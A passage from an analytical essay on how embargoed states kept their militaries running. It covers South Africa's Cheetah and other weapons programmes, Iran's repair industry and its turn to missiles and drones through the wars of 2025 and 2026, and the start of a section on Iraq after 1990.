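The Cheetah C needed the Atar 9K50, the engine of the Mirage F1. With its afterburner on, it produced about 15,900 pounds of thrust, a fifth more than the 9C in the older Mirages. Atlas had assembled 9K50s under licence in the 1970s. According to the CIA's 1990 paper, Atlas was now independently making a lighter, more reliable version.

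The blogger disagrees. He writes that South African industry was not advanced enough to make all the parts, so local production was uneconomic and most of the first Cheetahs kept their old engines. He suspects that a foreign air force with Mirage F1s, most likely Iraq's, exchanged spare engines for South African artillery, but he offers no direct evidence for this. South Africa's air force retired its F1 interceptors in 1992 and its F1 strike aircraft in 1997, and transferred some of their engines to the Cheetah C. Although tight budgets contributed to those retirements, a country with a productive engine factory would have had less reason to take engines from its newer fighters.

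The two accounts conflict less if "manufacture" meant assembling, overhauling and improving engines with some foreign parts. Atlas had experts who understood the Atar. According to Bayou Renaissance Man's *Weekend Wings #41* (2011), the air force gave Atlas and a state research council one F1-engined Mirage and a couple of spare engines so they could try to increase thrust. They reportedly gained about 10 per cent with better turbine blades and a welded compressor. Armscor also owned a company that made high-technology castings. This evidence does not establish whether Atlas could make turbine disks.

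The CIA's 1989 paper had identified the same weakness. By its count, only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China had successfully made high-performance jet engines. It concluded that South Africa would need reliable foreign supplies of key engine parts. After the embargo ended, engineers tested a Russian engine in a Cheetah. The engine improved performance impressively but upset the aircraft's balance, as the J79 had upset the Kfir's, and budget cuts helped end the project.

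### Tanks, guns and helicopters

South Africa made quicker progress with tanks. The Olifant was a British Centurion with a new engine, transmission and fire control system and a stabilised 105-millimetre gun. The CIA dates the first modifications to 1976 and 1977. The fleet grew from 141 Centurions in 1975 to 250 Centurions and Olifants in 1985 because South Africa secretly acquired many second-hand hulls in the 1970s. By 1989 the CIA listed the whole fleet as Olifants. Press reports credited Israel with helping, which is plausible because Israel had recently rebuilt its own Centurions.

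The G-5, a towed 155-millimetre gun, came closer to being a South African weapon. DeVore considers the G-5 and its self-propelled version, the G-6, the only wholly indigenous major weapons of the period. That is generous, because the plans South Africa obtained in 1976 were based on a design by a Canadian company, Space Research Corporation. In a 1989 paper, the CIA called the gun's resemblance to Belgian and Austrian models "far from coincidental". Still, Armscor showed a prototype in 1979 and began production in 1982, and the gun entered service a year later. In 1987 and 1988, when flying over Angola had become too dangerous, these guns often replaced air support.

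The Oryx transport helicopter shows how a state can disguise embargo evasion as domestic production. Officially, Atlas developed it from the French Puma, which the air force already flew, and built 50 between 1986 and 1991. In the 1990s, a Portuguese company, Beverley Securities, sued Eurocopter, the successor to the Puma's manufacturer, over unpaid commission. Beverley claimed that from 1986 it had helped deliver 50 kits to South Africa under a $3 billion contract that described them as Puma spares. Hennie van Vuuren gives a similar account, in which France built 66 new helicopters, supposedly for the Portuguese air force, and intermediaries sent them on to South Africa in pieces. Atlas has always maintained that the Oryx was its own work. Beverley had a motive to exaggerate its role, but the number of kits it claimed does match the number of helicopters. The air force did not publicly acknowledge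 the Oryx until 1991.

### What it cost and who helped

Armscor preferred to buy or adapt foreign technology where it could. In 1987 one of its senior officials claimed that South Africa could obtain any military technology it needed, usually at a premium and in US dollars. Much of this trade was not well hidden. Landgren (1989), in *Embargo Disimplemented*, identified France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Britain and the United States as sources of military technology. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Nations helping S.A. named*, she found that these countries had helped South Africa evade the embargo and build up a powerful arms industry.

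South Africa got round the embargo partly by buying civilian aircraft. The United States refused to sell it more C-130 military transports, but Lockheed, the maker, also sold a civilian version. A new South African airline, Safair, bought so many of these that it became their largest operator in the world, and much of its business came from the air force. According to the blogger, South Africa also got advanced technology from foreign intelligence agencies in exchange for Soviet missiles and launchers that its troops had captured in Angola.

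Prosecutions did little to stop the trade. In the best-known case, British authorities arrested the Coventry Four, a group of South Africans, in 1984 for smuggling military equipment. The blogger writes that such exposures never seriously inconvenienced the wider network. In 1990, the CIA similarly expected South Africa to suffer occasional setbacks and to accept them as a consequence of evading the embargo.

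The blogger estimates that each of the 71 Cheetahs cost well over twice as much as a new Mirage 2000, the contemporary French fighter, when research, tooling and production are included. He publishes no accounts to support this, but it is plausible that the Cheetah cost more, since South Africa paid smugglers' premiums and had only a small air force over which to spread development costs. Exports did not solve this problem. They totalled about $225 million in 1987, according to Armscor, but were mostly small arms and ammunition, and buyers were reluctant to be seen with a recognisably South African tank or aircraft.

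South Africa was also short of skilled workers. In its 1989 paper, the CIA blamed the continuing shortage on the country's "inadequate and inequitable education system." Apartheid, which had brought about the embargo, had therefore also reduced the number of people South Africa could train to overcome it, and this made foreign engineers more valuable.

### How the starting date changes the answer

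The measured length of South Africa's recovery depends more on the starting date chosen than on differences between the sources. The table gives the time from each of three dates, the voluntary embargo of 1963, the opening of Atlas in 1965 and the mandatory embargo of 1977.

| Step | Date | Years from 1963 | Years from 1965 | Years from 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Olifant tanks | 1976–77 | 13–14 | 11–12 | 0 |
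| G-5 gun enters production | 1982 | 19 | 17 | 5 |
| First Cheetah unveiled | 1986 | 23 | 21 | 9 |
| Last Cheetah D and E delivered | 1991 | 28 | 26 | 14 |
| First Cheetah C rolled out | 1993 | 30 | 28 | 16 |

Counted from the mandatory embargo of 1977, the Cheetah took nine years and the Olifant seems to have taken no time at all. But Atlas had spent the previous twelve years learning from Italian and French firms how to build the Impala and assemble the F1. Counting from 1965 is therefore a fairer measure of how long a country needs to build the ability to upgrade a fighter. Counting from 1977 is a better measure of how long the air force had to manage with ageing aircraft. Counted from the Cheetah's go-ahead in the early 1980s, the upgrade looks like a project of about five years.

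By this measure, South Africa looks much like Israel, whose Kfir entered service eight years after the French embargo and 22 years after the country set up its aircraft overhaul company. The similarity is less impressive because South Africa borrowed heavily from the Kfir, and the Cheetah would surely have taken longer without Israel's earlier work.

The CIA's estimate of how long South Africa's existing fighters would remain useful helps explain why nine years was soon enough to field upgraded ones. The Cheetah D and E arrived between 1986 and 1991, roughly when the agency had expected the old fleet to become obsolete, and the Cheetah C came just after. South Africa had this much time because it had bought new fighters immediately before the 1977 embargo. A state whose fleet was already old in 1977 would have run out of useful aircraft while its engineers were still working on the upgrades.

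### Whether safety came back

There is much less evidence about the Cheetah's safety than about its performance. In principle, the conversion restored much of the safety that the ageing Mirages had lost. Replacing fatigued parts and the main spar addressed the danger of an old airframe breaking up, and new ejection seats gave pilots a better chance of surviving if something else failed. The conversion therefore did more for safety than an upgrade of radar and weapons alone would have done.

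The air force was also willing to ground aircraft that it could no longer keep safe. Its British Shackleton maritime patrol aircraft reached the end of their fatigue lives in the early 1980s. Engineers had already replaced the wing spars once and judged that replacing them again would not be worth the money. The air force retired the aircraft with no real successor and gave up long-range armed patrols over the sea. The embargo caused this loss, but the retirement also showed that someone was tracking flying hours and had the authority to act on them.

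Data on accidents are poor. The CIA's tables of the shrinking Mirage III fleet do not separate crashes from combat losses and retirements, or show how many of the remaining aircraft could fly on a given day. The tables may also be rough, since they list 32 Mirage F1s in both 1985 and 1989, although South Africa had received 48, of which 32 were the strike version. The CIA expected age to cause more losses among the remaining Mirages, Canberras and Buccaneers, even with refurbishment.

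The engines leave the largest gap. An engine moved from a retired F1 to a Cheetah keeps its worn disks. The licences may have given Atlas the disks' life limits, but after 1977 the maker could not legally send corrections. It is unclear whether sympathetic French engineers passed them on informally. The air force flew the Cheetah until 2008, but without an accident record, that long and apparently uneventful peacetime career offers only limited reassurance.

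South Africa did better at protecting soldiers on the ground. After guerrillas began to mine the unpaved roads, its engineers designed the Buffel and Casspir, mine-resistant vehicles that used imported Unimog truck and Ford parts. According to DeVore, the vehicles kept losses low. As with Israel's tank armour, engineers could learn from each attack.

### The Carver and the CIA's forecast

South Africa's most ambitious aircraft was the Carver, a new fighter meant to replace the whole combat fleet from the mid-1990s. A former Dassault designer led the work, and the plan called for more than 4,000 engineers at its peak. By 1986 Atlas had chosen a light, single-engine design, but one Atar 9K50, the only engine available, could not deliver the range and weapon load the air force wanted. Atlas secretly tried to obtain newer French engines and failed. It then switched to two Atars, which made the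 aircraft larger and heavier and delayed it by at least two years. In 1988 the air force accepted that the Carver would be late and ordered the Cheetah C as a stopgap.

In January 1990 the CIA expected South Africa to produce a new generation of weapons during the 1990s. Ten months earlier, in a paper subtitled "One Step Behind", the agency had been more sceptical and had seen no obvious way for South Africa to obtain a suitable engine. The 1990 paper cited new information about foreign help. The agency now expected at least 100 of the new fighters and judged that South African shipyards could build frigates. It also judged that they could build a German-designed submarine, whose blueprints South Africa had reportedly obtained, in four to five years.

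Almost none of this happened. President F. W. de Klerk announced the Carver's cancellation in February 1991, before the single prototype had been completed. *Industrial Participation, Investment and Growth* (Batchelor and Dunne, 1999) reports that in November 1998 the government chose foreign suppliers for a 30-billion-rand arms programme. The government picked Sweden for fighters and Germany for corvettes (small warships) and submarines, three of the kinds of weapon the CIA had thought South Africa might build for itself.

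The forecast failed mainly because the agency expected demand for such weapons to continue. The war in Angola was ending, apartheid ended soon after, and the embargo was lifted in 1994, so South Africa no longer had to pay several times the market price for independence. The agency had mentioned falling tensions and warned that costly projects such as the fighter might be scaled back or delayed. It was also right about the age of the old fleet. It is unknown whether Atlas could have finished the Carver with enough money, but its trouble with engines suggests that the more sceptical 1989 paper was more accurate about the technical problem.

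The industry contracted quickly. Batchelor and Willett (1998), in *Disarmament and Defence Industrial Adjustment in South Africa*, describe drastic defence cuts from 1989 in what had been the developing world's largest arms industry. SIPRI, which published the book, notes that significant skills and technologies were lost or wasted because the government had no coherent policy for firms that closed. The new government wanted to keep some firms, partly so they could keep upgrading existing weapons. But people keep such skills only by using them, and the air force, now with one squadron of 28 Cheetahs, had much less work to offer.

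The decline continued after the arms purchases of 1998. Gopaul, van der Lingen and Oosthuizen report in *The South African Defence industry* that defence spending had fallen to 0.74 per cent of national income by 2022. They also found that local firms had fewer chances to prove their products with the country's own forces, which made foreign customers less confident in them. Pilots had also become scarce. Around 2010 the air force reportedly had only eight trained to fly its new Swedish fighters.

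Some of the retired Cheetahs went abroad. Chile bought five in 2003 to strip for parts for its own upgraded Mirages. Ecuador put its Cheetahs into service but later grounded them because it could no longer get spares.

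## Iran's military repair and upgrade industry since 1979

Iran lost its main arms supplier within a year, without the long warning that South Africa had. In early 1979, revolutionaries overthrew Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who had equipped his forces largely with American and British weapons. More than 40,000 American military advisers then left, according to Nadimi's *Iran's Air Forces* (2005). The air force suffered most because it had relied on American help more than the army or navy.

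The Shah had also built up repair firms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran*, a profile from around 2000, describes a policy of learning first to assemble, repair and maintain imported equipment, and later to produce it. Iran Aircraft Industries handled fighters, Iran Helicopter Industries helicopters, and Iran Electronics Industries military electronics. A fourth state body made small arms, rockets and artillery. From the mid-1970s Iran signed agreements to make foreign aircraft, helicopters and air-defence missiles under licence. The firms survived the revolution, but they had worked with their licensors for only a few years.

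### The cut-off and the war with Iraq

The US government banned further arms sales to Iran in March 1979 and suspended all export licences that November. Iraq invaded ten months later. By then the new government had purged thousands of officers it suspected of loyalty to the Shah. Little (2026), a colonel at US Central Command, notes in *Constrained Shield* that these purges had already weakened the regular forces when the war began. Shortages of both parts and personnel therefore contributed to the poor serviceability of equipment in those years.

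Iran fought mainly with equipment the Shah had bought, and its mechanics cannibalised some of it for parts. The number of Iran's American-made aircraft in service fell rapidly, according to the 2018 Arabian Aerospace article *Iran continues to return grounded jets to airworthy status*. Iran also used the clandestine arms market. In the best-known case, the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for its HAWK air-defence missiles in 1985 and 1986. The Federation of American Scientists lists China, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel, both German states and the Soviet Union among the countries whose direct or indirect technical help let Iran's arms industry grow.

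Meanwhile, when air force technicians took worn or damaged equipment apart for overhaul, they also drew blueprints of the parts so that factories could reproduce them. Universities and technical schools helped. By the last years of the war, which ended in 1988, the air force's Self-Sufficiency Jihad directorate ("jihad" here means a campaign) had opened overhaul workshops at several air bases. Iran had thus taken about eight years to develop the ability to overhaul at least some equipment at home.

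Iran shared many of its Western systems with China, which in return gave important help in setting up production lines for the copied parts. Copying works well for brackets, seals and pumps, but less well for turbine disks, whose safety depends on more than their shape.

Iran was slower to replace its technicians. Nadimi reports that the air force failed to set up training for a new generation of specialists in the early years after the revolution, and that an air university founded after the war only partly solved the problem. By 2005 experienced technicians were retiring, and the air force was gathering those who remained into central teams. Many of these technicians had presumably learned their trade from Americans in the 1970s.

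### How far each fleet recovered

Iran's fleets recovered to different degrees, and official announcements are often misleading about how far. The table lists the dated steps and the most advanced stage of recovery supported by reasonable evidence.

| Fleet | Dated steps | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cobra attack helicopters | In service in 2018; several modified versions by 2020 | Upgraded |
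| Chinook transport helicopters | In service in 2018 | Kept running, probably with overhaul at home |
| F-5 fighters | Azarakhsh version under development in the late 1990s; Saeqeh prototype by 2005; copied engine shown in 2016; Kowsar version shown in 2018 | Upgraded, with many parts made at home |
| C-130 transport aircraft | In service in 2005 and 2018 | Kept running, probably with overhaul at home |
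| Tanks | Licensed T-72 plant opened in 1997; Tiam hybrid shown in 2016; plan for 700 to 800 tanks announced in 2018 | Upgraded |
| HAWK air-defence missiles | Air-launched version by 2005; copied ground systems by 2020 | Copied and modified |

In *Lack of modern technologies hampers Iran's defense industry* (Atlantic Council, 2020), Robert Czulda, a Polish security scholar who has taught in Iran, calls repair the industry's greatest achievement. He adds that Iran makes some spare parts itself and reportedly smuggles in others, and that cannibalisation remains an important source. In April 2018 the air force announced that it had returned an F-4E Phantom to service after several years on the ground. The overhaul had taken 18 months and 18,000 hours of labour, or roughly ten years' work for one person.

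The Cobra is the clearest case of a helicopter upgrade. Iran bought the AH-1J in the 1970s and has since produced versions called the Panha 2091, the Toofan and the Toofan 2. It is less clear how many of these have new airframes. In an earlier article for Mönch, a defence publisher, Czulda found that other "domestically designed" helicopters were almost identical to the American Bell 206, and that the "fully home-made" Homa seemed to be a repainted and overhauled Bell 412. There is less evidence about the Chinook. It was still among the main helicopters of the army and air force in 2018, nearly forty years after the cut-off, so someone must have been overhauling the fleet. The dates of that work and the source of the parts are not public.

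The F-5 fighter shows how Iran turns repaired aircraft into "new" ones. The United States sold Iran 166 F-5E and F-5F aircraft in the 1970s, and 59 were still in operation, according to InsideHook, a magazine relaying figures from the aviation press. Iran's upgrade programme for them drew on ten universities and 72 private companies, and its engineers have copied most of the F-5's J85 engine. The Owj engine, which officials presented in 2016 as Iran's first indigenous turbojet, is a modified copy of the J85, according to Czulda. Copying a fighter engine is still a more difficult stage than South Africa is known to have reached, but it does not establish how reliable the Owj is or how many Iran can make. In 2020 the state aviation organisation reportedly agreed with the air force to increase production of the Owj and other engines, according to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons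 programmes.

In 2018 Iran presented the Kowsar, which it called its first domestically built fighter and "100%" native. Czulda argues that the Kowsar and its predecessors reuse F-5 parts, including fuselages. If he is right, each "new" fighter uses up an old one and the fleet does not grow. Evidence from a later handover ceremony supports his argument. Binnie compared the announcement with the defence ministry's photographs in *Iran announces delivery of Kowsar jets, shows F-5Fs*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. The photographs showed what appeared to be three two-seat F-5Fs, a type that Iran has flown since before the revolution.

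Iran repaired its old American transport aircraft, and the C-130 Hercules was still its main military transport aircraft in 2018. Around 2000, Iran was also preparing to build the Ukrainian Antonov 140 under licence, which gave it a manufacturer it could consult. Civil aviation also had trouble getting parts. In December 2024, the head of Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, Hossein Pourfarzaneh, announced that the country could now make critical engine parts for Airbus and Boeing airliners. The Caspian Post's *Iran Achieves Milestone in Local Production of Aircraft Engine Parts Amid Sanctions* (2024) reports that the work, done with the industrial company MAPNA, took nine years of reverse engineering and development.

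Nine years is a believable time for copying some engine parts, but the announcement does not specify which ones. Parts as different as a bracket and a turbine disk can be critical. To check the claim, an outside engineer would need part numbers, material tests, endurance results and a record of airliners flying with the parts. The man who made the claim heads the body responsible for aviation safety, so his organisation both promotes the parts and judges whether they are safe.

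Tanks were easier to improve, as they had been for Israel and South Africa. Iran has upgraded American, Soviet and Chinese models, adding a Slovenian fire control system to some and Russian reactive armour to others. The Tiam puts a Chinese turret on the hull of an American M47 from the 1950s. Czulda considers the Karrar, a rebuilt Soviet T-72, more promising, but rejects the claim that it surpasses Russia's T-90. He found no credible evidence that Iran had acquired better tank guns. As early as May 1998, an official declared Iran self-sufficient in armoured equipment, less than a year after the country opened a plant to build T-72s under a Russian licence. In 2018 Iran expected to produce only 50 to 60 new tanks a year.

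Iran first adapted the HAWK, an American ground-based missile, for launch from aircraft and later built two ground systems from it, the Mersad and the Shahin. Iran fields both alongside Russian weapons and its own designs, such as the long-range Bavar-373, according to *Case study Iran's air defence failure*, an article in a defence magazine. These air defences later faced a harder test in combat than any of Iran's other rebuilt equipment.

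### Accidents

In describing the poor condition of Iran's jets, Czulda counts at least twenty reported crashes from technical failures between 2003 and 2020. That is a little over one a year, in an air force that Nadimi said had about 220 combat aircraft in 2005. Calculating an accident rate would require knowing how many hours the aircraft flew. The count also relies on what Iran allowed the press to report and does not separate overhauled aircraft from those still awaiting overhaul.

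Among the causes, Czulda emphasises metal fatigue. Every airframe eventually develops tiny cracks that no repair can remove, and Iran cannot build modern airframes to replace the old ones. South Africa replaced much of the Mirage's fatigued structure when it built the Cheetah, but it is unclear how much structure Iran replaces when it turns an F-5 into a Kowsar.

The best-known accident of the period happened in December 2005, when an air force C-130 crashed into an apartment block in Tehran. Writing later that month, Nadimi linked several major air disasters of the previous decade to Iran's difficulty in maintaining its ageing military and civilian fleets. This is plausible as a general explanation, but he cites no investigation into this crash. Overall, the evidence suggests that Iran returned aircraft to service faster than it restored safety. It cannot show whether an overhauled aircraft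 was safer than one that had waited years for parts.

### What 70 or 90 per cent self-sufficiency means

Iranian officials have announced high levels of self-sufficiency for almost thirty years. In 1997 an official said that the army's aviation wing would make 90 per cent of its spare parts that year. Frantzman (2020) reported in *Iran Maintains Local Arms Industry despite Embargo* that by June 2020 the defence ministry was claiming a lower figure, 70 per cent, for aircraft and helicopter parts. The later figure may be lower because it covers more aircraft or was calculated differently. Neither claim comes with a published list of parts.

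| Date | Official claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Army aviation will make 90 per cent of its spare parts | Parts lists for each helicopter, and the share of the fleet able to fly |
| 2004 | Industry has made over 1,600 aircraft and about 3,900 engines | Serial numbers, and aircraft visible at air bases |
| 2017 | Arms production capacity has grown 100-fold | Yearly output compared with yearly spending |
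| June 2020 | 70 per cent of aircraft and helicopter parts are home-made | A list of the other 30 per cent, and their origin |
| September 2020 | Industry can make 38,000 military parts | Samples, test results and records of use |
| 2025 and 2026 | 90 per cent of weapons are home-made | Trade records, and foreign components in captured or crashed weapons |
| October 2026 | Production capacity is 2.5 times the pre-war level | Satellite images of factories, and estimates of monthly output |

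Public information is enough to make some of these claims look doubtful. If the industry had built more than 1,600 aircraft by 2004, far more of them should have been in service a year later, when Nadimi lists roughly 220 combat aircraft and 100 trainers, many of them foreign. The figure of 1,600 may include drones or overhauled aircraft. The 100-fold increase appears in the Middle East Institute's *Iran's arms production capacity has reportedly seen 100-fold increase under Rouhani*. President Hassan Rouhani said that the military budget had risen by 145 per cent in the same four years. With about two and a half times the money, a hundredfold rise in output is believable only for a few products that started from almost nothing.

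The number of parts is equally hard to interpret. In 1999, officials claimed that Iran made 14,000 kinds of aircraft parts. Jalilov (2020), in *Iran Showcases Domestically Manufactured Industrial Parts at Defense Exhibition*, reported a claim of 38,000 military parts. If the two figures are comparable, Iran made real progress. But in such counts a bolt counts as much as a turbine disk, and a helicopter with 90 per cent home-made parts still cannot fly if the missing 10 per cent includes its gearbox bearings.

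The best-known figure for Iran's arms industry is the share of defence equipment the country makes itself. In February 2025 a senior commander, Habibollah Sayyari, claimed that this was over 90 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). The defence ministry repeated the figure in August 2026, after two wars had damaged much of the industry. NAMPA's *Iran Producing 90% of Weapons, Ammunition Domestically* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as contrasting this with 90 per cent dependence before the revolution. Because the figure is a share and not a quantity, it could in theory have stayed the same while output collapsed, so it is a poor measure of what Iran can produce.

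Trade records suggest that Iran still depends on foreign gas turbines. *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, a June 2026 report by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that Iran's imports of high-powered gas turbines rose significantly between 2020 and 2025, and that almost all came through Turkey. Large warships often use these engines. Iran would have had less reason to import more of them if it could make enough itself, although some may have gone to civilian users.

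### Why Iran chose missiles and drones

Iran decided in 1985, during the war with Iraq, to build a complete missile industry. The embargo and the rising price of advanced equipment had pushed its factories towards cheaper and simpler weapons. Iran also could not defend itself well against air attack or expect to match its neighbours' new aircraft, but missiles let it threaten their cities and bases in return. Missiles and other strategic weapons remained the top priority even as military spending fell from $6.7 billion in 1991 to $4.7 billion in 1997, in 1997 prices.

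A missile also needs much less manufacturer support than a fighter. It flies once, so its structure does not accumulate fatigue over thousands of flights, and a cruise missile's small jet engine has to last for only one journey. Iran does not have to train or protect a pilot, and no crew is lost if a copied part fails. Fuel and electronics still age in storage, but missiles avoid much of the overhaul work that took 18,000 hours on one old Phantom.

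Politics also favoured missiles over the air force. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which exists to protect the revolution, controls most of the ballistic missiles. The air force belongs to the regular military, which the government has never fully trusted. By 2005 the IRGC's air arm was receiving relatively generous funds and recruiting the best technical graduates. In 2017 lawmakers approved a plan to raise military spending to 5 per cent of the budget, including money for long-range missiles. The Jerusalem Post describes Iran's investment as lopsided and says it left the country relatively weak in conventional forces.

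By 1991 Iran had announced its first home-made ballistic missiles, six years after deciding to make them, though it still relied heavily on Russian, Chinese and North Korean technology. Many of its later anti-ship missiles are versions of Chinese designs. One of them, the Raad, has an Iranian jet engine that Czulda identifies as a copy of a French one. Iranian engineers also adapted foreign drone technology and then improved it. Czulda considers them skilled in this field and notes that some Iranian systems were used in the attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil plant.

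Missiles and drones did not free Iran from foreign suppliers. Croucher (2026), in *How Iran can still build missiles*, uses American sanctions notices and court records to list what it still sought abroad:

- For the structure, Iranian buyers obtained American carbon fibre through Europe and Dubai. Prosecutors also charged a Chinese national with supplying a graphite that missile makers use in nose tips.
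- For guidance, they used a company in Beijing to obtain gyroscopes and accelerometers, the sensors that measure rotation and changes in speed.
- For solid fuel, one network had bought hundreds of tons of ingredients since 2023.
- For the factories themselves, they sought computer-controlled machine tools, including Taiwanese machines for the state aircraft maker.

These records give the American government's side, and an indictment is not proof of guilt. But two of the exporters, one of carbon fibre and one of machine tools, pleaded guilty. The buyers usually worked through several companies. One might order the goods, a second pay for them and a third ship them, so the manufacturer often did not know they were going to Iran.

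Iran's drones depend on imports too. CSIS reports that Iran needs a steady supply of foreign electronics and engines to make the Shahed-136, a cheap attack drone that it also sold to Russia. According to leaked documents from a Russian visit in November 2022, Iran could make about 5,000 engines and 500 airframes a year for this drone. If those figures are right, Iran could make far more engines than complete drones, though some of the engines would have contained imported parts.

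Iran also depends on foreign components for the machine tools in its factories. Iranian companies make computer-controlled machine tools but advertise them as containing controllers from Siemens of Germany or Fanuc of Japan. The controller turns a programme into the precise movements that shape a part. Chinese machines, which Iran now buys in place of many German ones, often contain the same controllers. A missile part that officials accurately describe as home-made may therefore have been cut by a machine with a Japanese controller.

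### What the wars of 2025 and 2026 tested

Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran in June 2025, and the United States later joined it. Israeli aircraft met little effective resistance and destroyed about 120 air-defence systems, roughly a third of Iran's total. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes the poor performance of an air-defence network that analysts had discussed at length before the war. In the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025), the analyst Justin Bronk judged that Israel could send fighters, and even drones, into Iranian airspace every day.

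Little, who used AI to help draft his paper, attributes the collapse of Iran's air defences mainly to a mixture of Russian, Chinese and Iranian systems that worked badly together and struggled to tell targets apart. The embargo probably contributed, because a country that buys from whoever will sell, and copies the rest, has no single manufacturer to make the parts work as one network. Home-made equipment does not fully explain the collapse, since Israel destroyed Russian S-300 batteries as well as Iranian Bavar-373s, and it attacked with F-35s, which are far more advanced than the threats the HAWK was designed to counter.

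Within weeks the regular forces claimed to have replaced the damaged systems from domestic stocks. Little concludes that they restored the numbers but not the quality. The Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *The Evolution of Iran's Asymmetric Air Defence Strategy* is more favourable, arguing that Iran's later adaptation offers a model for weaker states facing superior air forces. The next war gives this argument little support. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and American officials claimed broad control of the air early in the campaign. In the first days the attackers struck or sank vessels including some of Iran's home-built Mowj-class warships, which it had developed from a type in the Shah's navy.

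The rebuilt fighters seem to have been attacked mainly on the ground during the wars, since Little judges that the air force could not challenge modern Israeli or Western aircraft. Israel's military said on 8 March 2026 that it had targeted F-14s at Isfahan, and TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* includes satellite images of the base before and after the strikes.

Repair plants were also vulnerable to attack. JINSA's *U.S. and Israeli Strikes Against Iranian Targets* records a strike on 17 June 2025 on HESA, the aircraft manufacturer near Isfahan that had delivered the Kowsars, and also lists the national helicopter support company among the targets. *Airstrikes on Iran's Defense Industry Company for Aircraft Manufacturing*, by the Israeli research centre Alma, describes satellite images of further damage to HESA during the 2026 war and links the attack to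 the company's drone work. Militarnyi's *US Destroys Drone Engine Factory in Iran* reports that American forces hit a factory in Qom that made small jet engines and aviation components. Because Iran made aircraft, drones and engine parts in some of the same places, strikes on drone production also damaged its ability to support aircraft.

Estimates of the total damage differ. Chomsky, in *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*, reports a Central Command estimate from April 2026 that more than 85 per cent of defence industry facilities had been damaged. Unnamed officials told CBS that Iran's military losses were lower than the public statements suggested. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, finds that strikes between 2024 and 2026 targeted more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry,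 almost 20 in the cruise missile industry and more than 20 in the drone industry. A targeted site may have lost one building or all of them, and satellites cannot see into underground factories.

### Rebuilding

Iran recovered quickly after the June 2025 war. By February 2026 it reportedly had more missiles than before the war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. Alma Research's *Details on four of Iran's largest ballistic missile bases* (2026) found that workers had rebuilt several destroyed structures at a base in Isfahan province. JNS's *Israeli Air Force hits main Iranian explosives facility* reports that the Israeli military bombed Iran's main explosives plant in 2025, saw repairs there, and bombed it again.

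The second war did more damage. A month into it, *Iran's Missile Infrastructure Severely Strained After Weeks of Strikes* (Ley, 2026) reported damage at four plants that made missile propellant. Four experts expected that Iran could not produce short- and medium-range missiles while those plants were out of action. Yet by the summer Iran was assembling missiles again. Mint's *Iran Is Producing Ballistic Missiles Again*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, cites officials who believed low-rate production had probably resumed after a preliminary deal with the United States in mid-June. One official thought Iran had enough parts for at least a couple of hundred missiles.

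The experts may have been right about the plants, because Iran had stockpiled finished warheads, airframes and guidance systems before the war. Lamson therefore distinguishes assembling missiles from rebuilding the industry. He argues that Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from existing parts, but needs its damaged factories to replace those parts and improve its designs. Assembling missiles this way is similar to keeping an embargoed fleet running on stocks, and can continue only until the parts run out.

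Iran's leaders describe a much fuller recovery. In April 2026 the defence ministry said that some 9,000 companies across the country supported arms production, according to Iran International's *Iran says it produces over 1,000 types of weapons* (2026). The Tehran Times' *Iran rebuilds defense-industrial capacity after recent conflicts* later put the number at 9,300 and added that private and technology firms made up about two-thirds of the industrial base. Some independent evidence supports the claim that Iran had spread out its production. CSIS cites leaked documents from an Iranian defence company, according to which every drone plant had two replacement sites.

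In October 2026 the ministry's spokesman went further, claiming that weapons production capacity had reached 2.5 times its pre-war level (Press TV, *Weapons production capacity reaches 2.5 times pre-war level*, 2026). That would mean Iran had gained capacity while its enemies were bombing it. In November a Western official cited by Croucher estimated production at up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half the pre-war rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the spokesman was describing capacity for weapons in general and the official was estimating actual missile output. But Iran urgently needs to replace its missiles and is unlikely to leave most of its missile capacity unused, so the Western estimate is easier to believe. American intelligence put the remaining stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, with low confidence.

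Foreign supplies will affect how long this lasts. Before the war, many imports reached Iran through the United Arab Emirates, but Iran then fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at it. CSIS expects the trade to move to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. Soha's *Iran sản xuất tên lửa đạn đạo trở lại*, a Vietnamese summary of a CNN report, says Iran was using salvaged components and both repaired and undamaged production lines to make missiles, including air-defence missiles. It also relays a claim that China was still supplying missile components, which the Chinese foreign ministry denied.

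Much less is known about the plants that repair aircraft and helicopters. Reports of renewed production concern missiles, launchers, drones and air defences, but do not establish whether HESA or the helicopter company has resumed overhauls. In Little's view, Iran is likely to rebuild its air defences before its navy or its old air force.

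## Iraq under the embargo of 1990 to 2003

In 1990 Iraq had large oil reserves, engineers trained at home and abroad, and an arms industry that had spent much of the previous decade adapting weapons for the war with Iran. The United Nations imposed sanctions that August, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the industry almost stopped for several years. Failures like this are easy to overlook because states that rebuild their fleets attract more attention.

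Much of the evidence on Iraq comes from officials detained after the invasion of 2003. American, British and Australian investigators searched the country for weapons of mass destruction and also traced the history of its arms industry. That history, in the Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report* (2005), relies mainly on interviews with three of these officials, who had run the industry at different times. The investigators warned that detainees embellished their accounts, and each of the three had his own record to defend.

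### What Iraq could do by 1990

Iraq had already been through one embargo, when the Soviet Union, its main supplier, cut it off for the first 18 months of the 1980–1988 war with Iran. According to DeVore, Iraq bought from France, China, Italy and Egypt instead, and the Soviet Union then resumed sales. Iraq imported $43.5 billion worth of arms, four times as much as Iran. While Iran was teaching itself to repair American equipment, Iraq could usually buy more arms, so it probably had less reason to learn to overhaul what it had.

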